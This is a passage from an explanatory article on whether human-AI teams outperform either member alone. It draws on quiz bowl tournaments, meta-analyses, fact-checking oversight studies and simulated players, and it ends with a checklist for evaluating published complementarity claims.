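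The result depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI did better alone. When the humans did better, the combination beat both members by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one study, people classified about 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly and the AI about 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI again scored 73, and the combination scored 69.

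Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This may be true, but the pattern they observed could arise even if it isn't, because a weaker human has fewer chances to correct the AI and more chances to reject a right answer.

In the 2025 quiz bowl tournaments, teams of humans and AIs did better than someone who always knew whether to follow the humans or the AIs. Teams usually do worse than their AIs when the AIs are more accurate than the humans, as they were on average in these tournaments.

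Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no gain in a similar situation. They collected 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them. A program then chose the human or AI answer to each question based on how confident each was. On the 952 test questions, the majority answer among the humans was right 49.9 per cent of the time, the AI 68.9 per cent and the best combination 69.3 per cent. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

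Humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so the program captured only about a twentieth of the possible gain. The program could not identify which questions to give to the humans, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers when it was unsure. This raised human accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the increase was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

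Humans had even less opportunity to correct the AI in quiz bowl, where the humans were right and both AIs wrong on only 3.6 per cent of bonus parts. The quiz teams gained mainly by choosing between two AIs that disagreed, while Xu and colleagues used a single model. The quiz organisers also selected questions to expose differences between people and AI. Both features of the design make the quiz result look better without showing that the players relied on AI more sensibly. The result is also less impressive when compared with the best AI in the competition, which answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly, while the teams answered 81.7 per cent.

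Other differences may have made the players better at using advice. They were experienced, whereas many experiments recruit crowdworkers online for tasks they have never done. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Quiz players also found out quickly whether an answer had scored, so they could learn which AI to trust.

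*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 review to see whether such feedback matters. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and 30 questions. Where participants saw AI explanations but got no feedback, teams scored 0.31 standard deviations below their better member. With both explanations and feedback, teams scored 0.30 above that member, although the uncertainty range for this figure includes zero.

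Quiz bowl provides both, which might explain much of its good result. But the evidence comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. Quiz organisers could test this by withholding the right answers until the end of some randomly chosen games. If teams then became worse at choosing between their AIs, part of quiz bowl's advantage would come from immediate feedback, which many workplaces lack.

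### Medicine, law and the oversight of AI

Games have strengths as a model for expert work. The players know their subject and care about the result, while 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI, whereas quiz players encounter real systems and their weaknesses. A quiz may therefore be a better guide to how a doctor uses AI than a laboratory task on an unfamiliar subject.

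However, professionals often wait for feedback and may never get it. A doctor may not see a patient again, and a lawyer who loses a case cannot find out whether different advice would have won it. Their questions also may not have one clear answer, which affects the measurement. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a set of yes-or-no cases, and a panel of experts that decides which was right is wrong in 10 per cent of them. A doctor who always chose correctly would appear to choose wrongly in one case out of ten. That is more than the quiz teams' overall rate of under-reliance or over-reliance, so a difference of a few points between two groups of doctors could easily come from the panel's errors.

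Complementarity is possible in medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because the people and the models made different errors. But this result comes from pooling diagnoses, so it doesn't show that a doctor who sees an AI's advice will use it well.

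AI oversight, in which people check the work of AI systems, is closer to quiz bowl. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, humans were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Giving those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When the humans could also see evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

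This worked because humans did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, humans alone did worse than the AI even on the questions where it was least confident, answering 28.4 per cent correctly against the AI's 37.7 per cent. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that gave the best result on the same sentences, which probably exaggerates the gain slightly, but a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

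The kind of help also mattered. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and quotations did not. This supports Gor and colleagues' advice that explanations should cite evidence, although they based it on a study of trivia. The design advice may transfer better than the team's score. But as the raters gained experience, even the evidence stopped helping. Gor and colleagues' sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short to tell whether the same would happen to their teams.

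A more direct test of transfer would measure the same people in both settings. For example, researchers could score how well doctors judge AI advice in a medical quiz and on real cases with reliable later diagnoses. Even a carefully calculated quiz score is a good reason to trust a doctor's use of AI only if doctors who do well on the quiz also tend to do well on the real cases.

### Can a language model replace the human player?

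Games with people are slow and expensive, so QANTA ranks bonus systems with a simulated player, the language model GPT-4o mini. The model answers alone, sees another system's guess, confidence and explanation, and then gives a final answer. The system's "effect" is how much this help changes the model's accuracy. This procedure gives every system the same partner, which never gets tired, and lets builders test a new version without organising a tournament.

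The scores may also capture something that accuracy alone does not. Five strong systems on the leaderboard answer between 88.7 and 89.8 per cent of bonus parts correctly, but the most accurate has only the fourth-largest effect. The systems with larger effects may explain their answers better, or they may just explain them in a way that suits GPT-4o mini. Only a test with people could show which.

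There is already reason to doubt that the simulated player is a good substitute for human players. Help from one very inaccurate AI system cut the simulated player's accuracy by 31 points, so the player must have given up right answers on at least 31 per cent of all parts. In the 2025 tournaments, when human teams had the right answer and an AI gave a wrong one, the teams gave up their answer less than 5 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't exact because the tournament AIs were much better than this system, but experienced players would probably have learned to ignore such an inaccurate system within a few questions.

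The organisers could check the simulated player, GPT-4o mini, against the 1,440 bonus answers from 2025. For each answer, they could give the model the humans' first answer and the two AI suggestions, then compare its choice with the team's. Matching the overall adoption rate would not be enough, because a model could do that while accepting the wrong suggestions. The model should also match how often people adopt right answers, give up their own right answers and choose correctly between two AIs.

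Matching people's past choices is only a first step, since the Hanabi program that best predicted human moves was a terrible partner. The organisers would also have to show that the simulated player ranks new AI systems in the same order as people do. It should predict that ranking better than the systems' accuracy does, because otherwise accuracy alone would be enough. The organisers would have to repeat the check regularly, since builders who tune their systems to GPT-4o mini may find explanations that change the model's choices but not people's.

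### Why a result expires

The 2025 quiz teams worked with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations older than current models. For their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to read experimental papers and extract the statistics. Claude Fable 5.1 checked GPT-6 Astra's work on 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

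A rough calculation shows how a better AI could change the quiz result. Suppose one AI answers 95 per cent of bonus parts correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the humans'. Suppose also that the humans still answer 42.8 per cent correctly alone, keep 96 per cent of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and fail to adopt 5.8 per cent of the AI's right answers when they are wrong themselves.

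Gain from keeping right answers = 0.96 × 42.8 × 0.05 = 2.1 points

Loss from refusing right answers = 0.058 × 57.2 × 0.95 = 3.2 points

The team would now score about one point less than the AI, although its members judge advice as well as before. Under these assumptions, complementarity disappears once the AI is right more than about 92.5 per cent of the time. The best system on the 2026 leaderboard scored 89.8 per cent, though on different questions. An improvement of a few percentage points in the AI's accuracy can therefore change whether a team shows complementarity. This is not a forecast, because people might defer more to a better AI and organisers might write harder questions.

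Broad patterns can last longer. The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues reached the same overall result, although the earlier one mostly covered AI that did not generate text or images. However, the 2026 review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so the models people worked with were probably much older than the models used to read the papers.

A good method still works after these changes because researchers can repeat it with new systems. They still need the three scores, a first answer from the humans and a fair way of assigning AI teammates. Part of the update is easy because the 2025 questions and answers are public, so anyone can run a current model on the same bonus parts and calculate a new score for AI alone. The published answers may be in the model's training data, though, and researchers would need new games to learn how people respond to its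 advice.

The method also needs more answers as the AI improves. In the example, the humans are right and the AI wrong on only 2.1 per cent of parts. To measure how often people keep a right answer across 50 such cases, a researcher would need more than 2,300 answers.

### A checklist for published claims

Chance is easy to underestimate in a tournament where a few teams make many decisions. Even a very weak correlation between a team's decisions can make a small gain impossible to distinguish from luck. Suppose nine teams make 160 decisions each, and any two decisions by the same team have a correlation of 0.02. The variance of the average result is then about 1 + 159 × 0.02 = 4.2 times what it would be if the decisions were independent, so the 1,440 decisions give about as much information as 340 independent ones.

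A reader can use the following checks on any claim that people relied on AI appropriately or that a team achieved complementarity:

| Check | What the researchers should report | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Scores on the same questions for the humans, the best available AI and the team | They compare the team only with its humans or with an average AI |
| First answers | What people answered before seeing advice, with a reason to get it right | The first answer earned nothing, or nobody recorded it |
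| Hard cases | Separate results where the human and the AI disagreed, with the number of cases | One overall rate includes many easy decisions |
| Incentives | What each choice earned or cost, and accuracy separately from points | People had to pay for advice, and the researchers treat low use as distrust |
| Chance | A margin of error that allows for repeated decisions by the same people | They treat thousands of decisions by a few teams as independent |
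| Selection | How they chose the questions, people and AI systems, with results for each type of question | They chose questions because an AI had failed on them |
| Date | The exact models and when people used them | They draw conclusions about "AI" from models that better ones have replaced |
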